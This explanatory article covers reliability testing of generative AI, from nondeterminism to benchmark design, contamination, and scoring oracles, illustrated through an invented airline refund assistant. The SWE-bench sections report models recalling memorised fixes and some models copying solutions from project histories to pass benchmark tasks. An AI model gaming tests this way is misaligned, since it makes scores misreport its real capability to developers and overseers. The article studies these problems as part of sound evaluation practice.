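# Benchmarking and exploratory testing of generative AI for reliability, and their limits

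## What reliability means when the same question can get different answers

Generative AI systems produce text, code or images on request, and most can answer the same request differently each time. Anyone who plans to depend on such a system therefore needs to know how reliable it is, meaning how consistently it gives acceptable outputs across repeated runs, across different wordings of a request, and over time. Much of the evidence comes from benchmarking, in which people give the system a fixed set of tasks and score the results, and exploratory testing, in which a person probes the system by hand and uses each result to choose the next test.

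A hypothetical airline's assistant handles 10,000 refund conversations a week. The airline will accept a wrong refund in at most one conversation in 1,000, or ten a week. The assistant is built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The text given to the model, called the prompt, contains the customer's message, the airline's instructions, the refund policy, the conversation so far and perhaps the booking record.

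The model alone can only return text. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the prompt, keeps the memory, holds the settings and connects the model to tools. The invented airline's tools look up a booking, issue a refund or pass the customer to a human. An agent is a language model that acts through tools over several steps. A run is one attempt by the system at one test.

### Sampling

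A language model writes one token at a time. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Software called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text so far, and the process repeats. The decoder usually picks at random, weighted by the probabilities, which is called sampling. Sampling is the most familiar cause of non-determinism, which means that the same input can produce different outputs.

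A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the highest-scoring tokens. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this through for a toy refund agent that has four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

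| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

In 10,000 draws, the agent denies the request about 192 times at temperature 1 and about eight times at 0.5. Lowering the temperature makes unlikely choices rarer, but they remain possible at any setting above zero, and the most likely choice can still be wrong.

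In an ordinary chatbot, a different token often changes only the phrasing. An agent's harness reads some of the model's output as commands, so a different token can turn an order lookup into an escalation. The result of that action then goes into the next prompt. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the variation compounds in two nested loops, because each token affects later tokens and each action affects later actions.

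### Differences that remain at temperature zero

Identical prompts often get different answers even at temperature zero, where the decoder always takes the highest-scoring token, with no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports an experiment on this. Researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, with 992 giving the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

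The cause is that computers keep a limited number of digits and round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects how the software divides up the sums. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four numbers. For a batch of one, two processors share the work and compute (a + b) + (c + d). For a batch of four, a single processor adds a, b, c and d in sequence. The model's scores may then differ in their last digits. This usually has no visible effect, but if two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one scores highest, and all the later text builds on that token.

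Thinking Machines Lab found that the same question can get different answers mainly because the load on the server varies with how many other people are using it. A popular explanation is that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that the same multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same graphics chip, gives exactly the same result each time. A test run on a quiet Sunday night could therefore miss an answer that the invented airline's customers get on a busy Monday morning.

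The researchers then rewrote the operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. But the new operations were slower. In a separate timing test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of their two versions.

Engineers have since made deterministic operation easier to switch on, though it still slows models down and has gaps. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. SGLang's developers recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. In tests reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed determinism cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. Zhao and colleagues recovered some of the speed by keeping the batch at a fixed size, which raised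 throughput by 15 to 324% over the earlier deterministic methods.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether the deterministic modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, are in fact deterministic. They ran four set-ups on two small models, varying factors such as the batch size and how the server split up a long prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, three set-ups matched in every comparison. The fourth matched in only 3 of 384 cases when the researchers compared scores computed token by token with scores recomputed from the finished text. On Gemma 3 4B, all four set-ups produced mismatches in every kind of test. The team's own engine, whose design is backed by a formal proof, matched in all 5,488 comparisons. A match required every bit of the model's scores to be identical, so a mismatch need not change any words in the answer.

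All this helps organisations that run their own servers, but a company that rents a model over the internet has less control. Some providers accept a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, but Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* promises only a "best effort" to repeat a response. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out the temperature setting. Anthropic began rejecting non-default temperatures with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, so testers of these models can't set the temperature to zero.

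Even perfect determinism would guarantee only the same answer to the same prompt, and customers rarely write identical prompts. The answer might not be good either. Qin and colleagues note that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still compute the wrong thing. For the invented airline, a deterministic mode would be most useful after something has gone wrong, when an engineer wants to replay the conversation.

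### Changes between runs

Sometimes the answer differs because the model's input has changed between runs. The harness may retrieve a different passage of the refund policy, a booking may have changed, or a tool may have timed out. Agents also alter the environment they are tested in. If the invented assistant issues a refund in its first run, the second run starts from a booking that already has a refund on it. The airline has to restore the booking before it can repeat the test properly. Hydari and Iqbal recommend that testers freeze such data, or record it and play it back.

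The model can also change. Anthropic's guide for developers moving to Claude Fable 5.2 describes a setting called effort, which controls how deeply the model thinks before it answers. The default is medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and high on Claude Fable 5.2, so a developer who never set it and switches from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 will see different costs, response times and results, but no error message. Instructions can also lose their effect. Telling the model to answer without deliberating usually works on Claude Fable 5.1, but in Anthropic's tests it did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. The guide advises developers to rerun their own evaluations when they switch. For the same reason, a test result is hard to interpret later unless the tester recorded the model version, prompt, settings and data behind it.

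### Reliability, accuracy and uptime

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, but it doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Suppose two assistants each answer ten questions ten times, and both are 90% accurate. The first gets one question wrong on every run and the rest always right, while the second gets each question wrong once. The airline could send the first assistant's bad question to human staff and trust it with the others, but it couldn't safely leave any question to the second. Consistency alone doesn't make an assistant reliable either, since it could give the same wrong refund every time.

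Engineers who run servers often use "reliability" to mean uptime, the share of time a service is available. A server can have perfect uptime, responding to every request all year, while the assistant running on it refunds the wrong passengers.

In psychology and statistics, reliability is a property of a measurement. A reliable test gives the same score again if nothing about the person has changed. This sense matters for AI because the scoring can vary as well as the answers. Two human reviewers may score the same refund conversation differently, and so may two runs of an LLM judge, a language model that scores another system's outputs. If the assistant's score drops from one week to the next, the airline has to ask whether the assistant got worse or the scoring changed.

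### Why exact-match tests stop working

Tests of ordinary software rely on determinism. A function given the same input should return the same output, so each test clearly passes or fails. The AI Alliance's *Testing Generative AI Agent Applications*, a guide for business developers, contrasts this approach with that of AI researchers, who might report that a model scores 85% on a mathematics benchmark. Whether 85% is good enough depends on the application.

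An exact-match test for the invented assistant might require the reply "We have refunded €240 to your card." The reply "Your €240 is on its way back to your card" would fail, though it is equally good. The developer could loosen the test to check only for "240", but then "We cannot refund the €240 fare" would pass. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, attribute the problem to an open-ended output space, in which one input has many valid answers.

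Whether a test passes is now partly a matter of chance, which better matching would not fix. If the assistant passes each of 200 tests on 99% of runs, and the failures are independent, the whole suite passes only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). This undermines regression tests, which developers rerun after each change to see whether something that worked has broken. A failure may have nothing to do with the latest change, and a pass may be luck. Developers who get used to this tend to rerun the suite until it passes, which hides the failures they need to count. Ma and colleagues suggest testing for consistent behaviour instead. In their example, a model receives 100 differently worded descriptions of the same programming task and should produce working code for at least 95.

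Conventional tests are still useful because most of an AI application is ordinary code. Ma and colleagues divide an application into three layers: an outer shell of interfaces and tools, a middle layer that assembles the prompt, and the model itself. Conventional tests work well on the shell. If the invented airline's payment code must reject any refund larger than the fare, a developer can check that rule with a conventional test and expect the same result each time. Tests of the middle layer have to combine checks of its logic with judgments about meaning, and the model needs statistical evaluation.

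The layers also show why testing a model differs from testing an application. A model's published benchmark score was measured with someone else's harness and prompts, but the airline's customers deal with the whole application. If the harness retrieves last year's refund policy, even an excellent model will apply the wrong rules, and testing the model alone won't reveal the problem. Conversely, the model may propose an absurd refund that the payment code blocks. Ma and colleagues observe that many faults arise in the flow of data between layers, so separate tests of each part can all pass while the application fails. The airline has to test the whole application because its limit of one wrong refund in 1,000 conversations applies to the application.

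### Benchmarks and exploration

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Because the tasks stay the same, testers can compare two models, or the same assistant before and after a change. Every benchmark needs an oracle, which is a means of deciding whether an output is acceptable. In an exact-match test, the oracle is a stored sentence. For the invented airline, a better oracle would compare the refund in the payment records with the amount the policy allows, and ignore the wording of the reply.

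Testers also want to know their coverage, which is how much of some defined space the tests have reached. For ordinary software, that space is often the code, and a tool can count the lines that the tests have run. Testers learn little about an AI application from that count, because one polite request about one cancelled flight might run most of the assistant's harness code and still leave nearly every kind of customer untested. The airline would do better to measure coverage over kinds of request, but someone has to list them and will include only the kinds they have thought of.

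Exploratory testing deals with this weakness. Cem Kaner, a software tester, introduced the term in the 1980s for testing in which a person designs, runs and interprets tests at the same time. James Bach, another tester, helped turn it into a discipline that people could teach and manage.

A benchmark measures failures that someone has already thought of, and testers explore to find others. The invented airline's benchmark might cover cancelled flights, missed connections and duplicate payments. While trying something else, a tester notices that the assistant becomes unusually accommodating when a customer mentions a death in the family. She tries the same story with a non-refundable ticket, and the assistant issues a refund that the policy forbids, a failure no one had written a test for. One refund doesn't tell her how often this happens, so she adds the case to the benchmark, where she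 can run it repeatedly.

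## Stating the reliability claim and choosing the benchmarks

Two testers could disagree about what the invented airline's limit of one wrong refund in 1,000 conversations means. One might count a refund that is 50 cents short as wrong, while the other might not. One might count a customer who comes back three times as three conversations, and the other as one. Until the airline settles such questions, nobody can tell whether a test result meets the limit.

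Several public bodies have written guidance on this stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It builds on NIST AI 800-2 and links to the draft rather than a final version. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) for companies that build applications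 on language models. The kit draws on a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real applications.

### Failure, exposure and tolerated rate

The network advises evaluators to decide first why they are testing, because the purpose affects every later choice. They then define the construct, which is the specific ability or behaviour they want to measure, and note what they are leaving out. The invented airline wants to decide whether the assistant may issue refunds without human approval, so its construct is correct refund decisions, which excludes politeness and speed.

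The airline next counts a refund decision as a failure if the amount in the payment records differs by more than €1 from what the policy allows. That includes refusing a customer who was entitled to money. The airline also grades failures by severity. Paying €20 too much is a nuisance, but sending a refund to a stranger's card is serious. The airline will accept that in at most one conversation in 100,000, or about one every ten weeks. Testing the assistant alone could hardly establish a rate that low. The airline would do better to have its payment code reject any card that did not pay for the booking, and test that code conventionally.

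IMDA lists five risks that are useful for checking what the definition has missed: hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leakage, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which users write to try to make the application break its rules. The invented assistant could get every refund right and still describe a fare rule that doesn't exist, or reveal another passenger's booking. Neither is a wrong refund, so the airline needs separate claims for them.

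The unit of exposure is what the airline counts failures against. Suppose that in one week 10,000 conversations contain 50,000 replies and lead to 4,000 payments, ten of them wrong. The failure rate is then one in 1,000 conversations, one in 5,000 replies or one in 400 payments. A vendor could quote whichever rate looks best. The airline chooses conversations because it knows how many to expect.

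IMDA rejects a universal baseline for the tolerated error rate and leaves each organisation to set its own threshold, because a medical diagnosis application needs more accuracy than one for general customer enquiries. The network suggests human performance as one point of comparison. If the invented airline's staff make two wrong decisions per 1,000 conversations, a limit of one per 1,000 means the assistant must make half as many. At an average cost of €150 per mistake, that limit also caps the expected loss at €1,500 a week.

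The full claim might read, "With this model version, prompt and refund policy, the assistant makes a wrong refund decision in at most one of every 1,000 refund conversations, in the mix that customers normally bring." The phrase "the mix that customers normally bring" needs its own definition.

### The operational profile

An operational profile lists the kinds of request a system meets in use, with their frequencies. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, developed the idea for conventional software. He argued that testers should spend their effort roughly in proportion to use, so that the failures users would meet most often come to light first. The invented airline can draw up a first profile from its call centre's records:

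| Request (invented figures) | Share | Conversations a week | Wrong decisions per 1,000 | Expected wrong decisions a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline cancelled the flight | 45% | 4,500 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Customer cancels a flexible ticket | 25% | 2,500 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Delay or missed connection | 15% | 1,500 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Customer cancels a non-refundable ticket | 10% | 1,000 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Duplicate payment | 4% | 400 | 1 | 0.4 |
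| Death or serious illness | 1% | 100 | 40 | 4.0 |

If pᵢ is the share of request type i and fᵢ is its failure rate, the overall failure rate is

F = Σᵢ pᵢfᵢ

Here that gives 10.7 wrong decisions per 10,000 conversations, just over the limit of ten. A benchmark with equal numbers of each request would give about 75 per 10,000, seven times the rate that customers would meet. Requests about death and illness make up 1% of conversations but produce more than a third of the wrong decisions. A benchmark that left them out would give about 7 per 10,000, and the assistant would seem to pass.

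The profile is an estimate. People may write to a chatbot differently from how they speak to a person, and a storm could raise the share of requests about cancelled flights from 45% to 80% overnight, so the airline might keep a second profile for bad weather. The form of the requests also matters. The network recommends that tests of a customer-facing application approximate real prompts, styles of interaction and task complexity, so the airline should not turn a profile built from phone calls into a set of neat one-sentence questions.

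### Choosing among public benchmarks

Once the airline has written down the claim and the profile, it can look for existing tests. The network advises evaluators to survey the public benchmarks, record what each is meant to measure, and read some of the test items. They should ask whether a benchmark measures the construct directly, is only related to it, or predicts an outcome they care about. They should also check its difficulty, because a test that every model passes or every model fails can't show which models are more reliable. Other considerations are the number and variety of items (a later section covers sample size), the cost, and whether models may have seen the questions before.

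IMDA recommends a public benchmark only if it is well designed and represents the application's context. Its list of suggested benchmarks includes several for prompt attacks, and the invented airline could adapt these benchmarks. The list has none for data leakage or biased decisions, because leakage depends on what data an application can access and bias depends on what counts as fair in its setting.

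The closest public benchmark to the airline's use would be one for customer-service agents. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, lists two of these, τ²-Bench Telecom and τ³-Banking, among the "legacy" evaluations on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Even a current benchmark would use another company's policies and customers.

In its draft, NIST sees automated benchmarks as most useful when time, expertise or money is short, and accepts that they can't meet every objective. The network adds that automation can change what people measure without their noticing, because they start to favour whatever a machine can score. For the invented airline, the refund amount is easy to check automatically. It is much harder to check whether the assistant explained a refusal clearly, so a purely automated suite would probably leave that out.

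### Whether a benchmark measures what it claims to

A benchmark has construct validity if it measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the concept because they can't observe traits such as personality directly, and testers have the same difficulty with "reasoning" or "safety" in a language model.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well benchmark designers deal with this. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model cut those to 522. Twenty-nine experts read the 522 and kept 445. For each paper kept, an expert answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, how its designers chose the tasks and scored the answers, and what they concluded.

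About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. "Harmlessness", for instance, has many possible meanings. Sampling was often weak. The designers took all their test items from datasets that happened to be at hand in 12.3% of cases, and some of them in another 27.0%. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching to score answers. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others couldn't easily tell whether a difference between two models was real or due to chance.

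These shares are somewhat uncertain. Most papers had one main reviewer, and when a second reviewer coded 46 of them, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released outside conferences. Still, 16.0% is so low that correcting a moderate amount of miscoding would leave it low.

The team drew up eight recommendations, which the invented airline could apply as follows:

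| Recommendation from Bean and colleagues | What the invented airline might do |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Write down what a wrong refund is, and score reading the policy separately from calculating the amount |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Accept any clear reply, so that odd formatting does not count as a wrong refund |
| Construct a representative dataset | Draw conversations from every row of the profile and add rewordings |
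| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Record how old phone calls differ from chats |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some conversations from the people who tune the prompt |
| Use statistics to compare models | Report a margin of error with every score |
| Analyse the errors | Read the failed conversations and look for causes unrelated to refund policy, such as a slow tool |
| Justify construct validity | Explain why these tests should predict wrong refunds in use |

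Sampling can distort a result even when every question is sound. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses an exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score would not predict how a model handles larger ones.

The team also examined GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judged it generally valid as a test of school mathematics. They were more critical of treating a GSM8K score as evidence of general logical reasoning. The airline would make the same mistake if it chose a model for its "reasoning" score and assumed the model could therefore apply a refund policy.

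### Contamination, saturation and the end of SWE-bench Verified

Even a valid benchmark can become less useful through saturation or contamination. A benchmark is saturated when scores are too high to separate the best models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the example of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers have reached the model before the test. The model may then do well by recalling answers it could not have worked out. Both problems, along with some badly written tests, helped to end one of the most widely used benchmarks of coding ability.

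The original SWE-bench, from 2023, used real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model received the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and had to fix the problem. Hidden tests then checked that the bug was gone and that nothing else had broken. Many of these tests came from the human programmer's repair, and some required details that weren't in the bug report. In one task, a model had to produce a warning with the exact wording that the programmers had agreed on in a discussion it couldn't see.

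OpenAI therefore hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that they flagged 38.3% for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded every task in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault, 68.3% in all, and released 500 of the remaining tasks in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also improved among tasks of similar difficulty, so easier tasks don't fully explain the gain. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks, because the projects were public.

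By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up only six points in half a year. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults, despite the earlier screening. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name missing from the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for unrequested features.

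That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, only slightly above what the best models had reached. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and roughly which release had introduced it.

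OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task, for up to 15 turns, to find out what they remembered. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original repair or specific wording for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. Faulty tests lowered scores while contamination raised them, so no one could say what a gain of a few points meant. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same.

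Outside estimates of the share of flawed tasks had been lower. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had put it at 5 to 10%, partly because three people had checked each task. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks, as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. The best score on the benchmark's public portion had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped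 SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

The invented airline could repeat these mistakes on a small scale. If it takes its test cases from old conversations, the "correct" outcome may depend on a phone call that isn't included in the assistant's input.

### Hidden test sets and what they cost

The obvious defence against contamination is to keep the questions secret. NIST began a programme that does this, called AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. Organisations submit datasets and tasks, and developers submit models. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme opened with three tests and results from one model, though NIST (2026) describes plans for hundreds of tests in the road map. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page lists the first three tasks as image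 analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the airline could learn nothing about refunds from the results. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the agency warned against reading too much into early results.

Keeping test questions secret is expensive, because someone has to write new ones and pay people to check them. OpenAI describes privately written tasks with trained human graders as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because outsiders can't examine the tasks as they could with SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks were public. When testers use a commercial model over the internet, the questions pass through the provider's servers, so secrecy depends partly on the provider keeping its promises.

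A developer sometimes has privileged access to a benchmark from the start. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics run by Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier, with their solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20. This split allowed a rough check for contamination. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in at least one of two attempts. Five were among the 20 withheld problems (25%) and three were among the 28 that OpenAI had (11%). There was no sign that access had helped, though eight solutions are too few to settle the question.

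### A nearly solved benchmark and one built from paid work

Keeping a benchmark's questions hidden doesn't prevent saturation. When Epoch launched FrontierMath's Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98%.

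The Remote Labor Index has lasted longer. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and reviewers judge whether the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at the benchmark's release in October 2025. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The center had also given the newer models a stronger harness, which may account for part of the gain. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

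In Anthropic's table, GPT-6 Astra scores about 21% on the index, which means it produces acceptable work on about one freelance project in five. The same model solves nearly every problem in a set of research-level mathematics problems. This difference may be partly because a mathematics problem states everything the solver needs and has one answer, whereas a client's project has many requirements and can fail on any of them.

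Refund conversations share features with both. The correct amount is usually a single number, but the assistant has to work it out from what a confused customer says, a booking record and several pages of policy. The airline can't infer its failure rate from either score.

### Why benchmarks have worked anyway

The history of AI suggests that benchmarks are useful despite their many faults. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how poor results on a speech benchmark in 1987 helped bring on a long decline in AI funding. In 2012, a neural network's success on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, helped revive the field.

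The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of the criticisms of benchmarking but still defends it. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Models that improved on ImageNet generally improved elsewhere too, even though researchers had put their test data on the internet and competed on it for years. According to statistical theory, they should have kept the data private, because competing on it for so long should have produced models that were good at the test and little else.

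Hardt's explanation is that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another much better than scores do. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested this in *ImageNot*, using a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as possible. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

Suppose two models score 96% and 92% on a public benchmark, and 88% and 81% on the airline's own conversations. The public benchmark ranks the models correctly, which is enough for choosing which one to buy. But the reliability claim is about the failure rate, and the better model's failure rate rises from 4% on the benchmark to 12% on the airline's conversations.

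Even the rankings have become less dependable with language models. Hardt points out that nobody outside the developer knows what a model was trained on, so a weaker model may rank higher because it was trained more for the test. Leaderboards that combine many tasks are also less stable. If a leaderboard averages each model's rank across tasks, a weak newcomer that beats one of the leaders on a single task worsens that leader's average rank and can change which model comes first.

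In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) found that existing benchmarks rank language models in contradictory ways, even when they are supposed to test similar skills. When they gave every model the same extra training for a benchmark before testing it, the rankings agreed much better, and a single underlying factor accounted for 85% of the variation across models.

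The remedy suits a company that plans to train a model further. The invented airline will rent a model and use it without further training, and Zhang and colleagues accept that ordinary testing remains useful for judging a model that is ready to deploy. If a model has already been trained extensively on customer service, the airline benefits, provided the model learned the task and not the answers to the test.

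### Building the airline's own benchmark

The airline can use public rankings to draw up a shortlist, but it needs a private benchmark to test its claim. NIST is working on guidance for this. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the August draft, NIST AI 200-2, which sets out a four-stage method for building an evaluation around an organisation's own objectives. NIST (2026) took comments on the draft until 6 October.

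The invented airline starts with past conversations, removes personal details and recreates each booking in a test system. Refund specialists work out the correct refund from the written policy, using only the information the assistant would have. This restriction guards against the fault that spoiled many SWE-bench tasks.

If the airline drew 1,000 conversations in proportion to its profile, only ten would involve a death or serious illness. It therefore draws 150 of those and fewer routine cancellations, then weights the results for each type of request by its share of the profile. The extra cases give a better estimate of the failure rate for these rare and troublesome requests, and the weighting stops them from inflating the overall failure rate.

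The airline also hides a third of the conversations from the engineers who write the assistant's prompt. Engineers who adjust a prompt until it passes the other two-thirds may end up with one that works on those conversations and few others. If the assistant does much worse on the hidden third, the airline should believe that result. Whenever the refund policy changes, someone has to work out the correct amounts again, or the assistant will lose points for following the new rules.

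## Scoring the answers and checking the scorers

The invented airline now has a set of test conversations, each stored with the refund its specialists worked out. The next step is to choose the oracles, which are the methods for judging whether an output is acceptable. Software testers call the lack of an easy and dependable method the oracle problem. A faulty oracle gives a wrong pass rate even if the tests closely match real use.

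### Kinds of oracle

Most test suites need several oracles, because each misses something. The invented airline might use all of these:

| Oracle | Example for the invented airline | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The assistant must label each request with one of six fixed categories | Any departure from the stored answer | Right answers in a different form |
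| State check | The payment records must show one refund of €240 to the original card | Wrong, missing or duplicate payments | False statements to the customer |
| Executable test | A script submits the assistant's payment request twice in a test system, and only one payment may go through | Output that doesn't work | Faults that no test exercises |
| Rubric | A refusal must name the fare rule, give the reason and explain how to appeal | Omissions in free text | Anything that isn't on the list |
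| Human grader | A refund specialist decides whether the explanation was fair | Problems that nobody anticipated | Faults a tired or hurried reader overlooks |
| LLM judge | A second model reads the conversation and applies the rubric | Much of what a human grader would, in far greater volume | Errors that the judge itself tends to make |
| Metamorphic relation | Changing the customer's name must leave the refund the same | Inconsistent treatment, with no stored answer needed | Errors that affect both versions equally |

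Exact-match scoring suits answers that have only one proper form. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark of Australian clinical policy, found that models lost points for writing "the entire limb" where the key had `entire_limb`. When nine such questions were changed to multiple choice, the number of apparent reasoning failures on them fell from 107 to 16. The paper acknowledges that the listed options may also have made the questions easier.

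The state check suits the airline's claim about refunds, but when the correct outcome is no refund, an assistant that crashes or never replies passes too, because it leaves the records unchanged. The airline therefore also needs to check that the customer got an answer. Executable tests can be too lax, but they can also be too narrow, as when tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected valid repairs.

Rubrics break a vague question about quality into several precise ones, but small grading errors add up when a reply has to satisfy every criterion. Suppose a rubric has eight criteria, and the grader has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each one that a reply satisfies. If the mistakes are independent, a reply that satisfies all eight passes only 66% of the time.

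### Metamorphic relations

T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed metamorphic testing in 1998 for programs whose correct output is hard to work out. A tester may not know the sine of a particular angle, but sin(x) must equal sin(π − x), so a program that gives different values for the two has a bug.

For the invented airline, some changes to a request, such as a different name, a ruder tone, or the same facts in another order, should not change the refund. Other changes should alter it in a known way. If two passengers on the same fare cancel instead of one, the refund should double. If the policy allows free cancellation until 24 hours before departure, moving the request from 25 hours before to 23 should change the answer from a refund to a refusal. The airline can produce thousands of such pairs of requests from old conversations without asking a specialist to calculate any refunds.

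An assistant that wrongly deducts €30 from every passenger's refund would always pass the name test and the two-passenger test. A relation can also be wrong. For example, a tester might expect the same answer after changing "my husband" to "my friend", but that change may affect what a customer can claim after a death.

Non-determinism complicates the comparison. Suppose the assistant's decisions differ in 2% of pairs when testers send the same message twice, and in 5% when they reword it. Only about three of those five percentage points come from the rewording, so the airline needs the 2% figure to interpret the 5% figure.

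Few leading benchmarks test for this kind of consistency, according to *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). The benchmark groups simple tasks into families of four related prompts. In one task, the model must count how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers knew of no earlier benchmark that measured consistency across prompt variants as well as repeated runs, for both text and images.

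### Verdicts on one run and on several

*Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) presents a taxonomy of test cases for language models with two levels of oracle. An atomic oracle, such as a strict comparison, a similarity score or a human reviewer, judges a single run. An aggregated oracle applies an atomic oracle to several runs of the same test and combines the verdicts, for example by majority vote.

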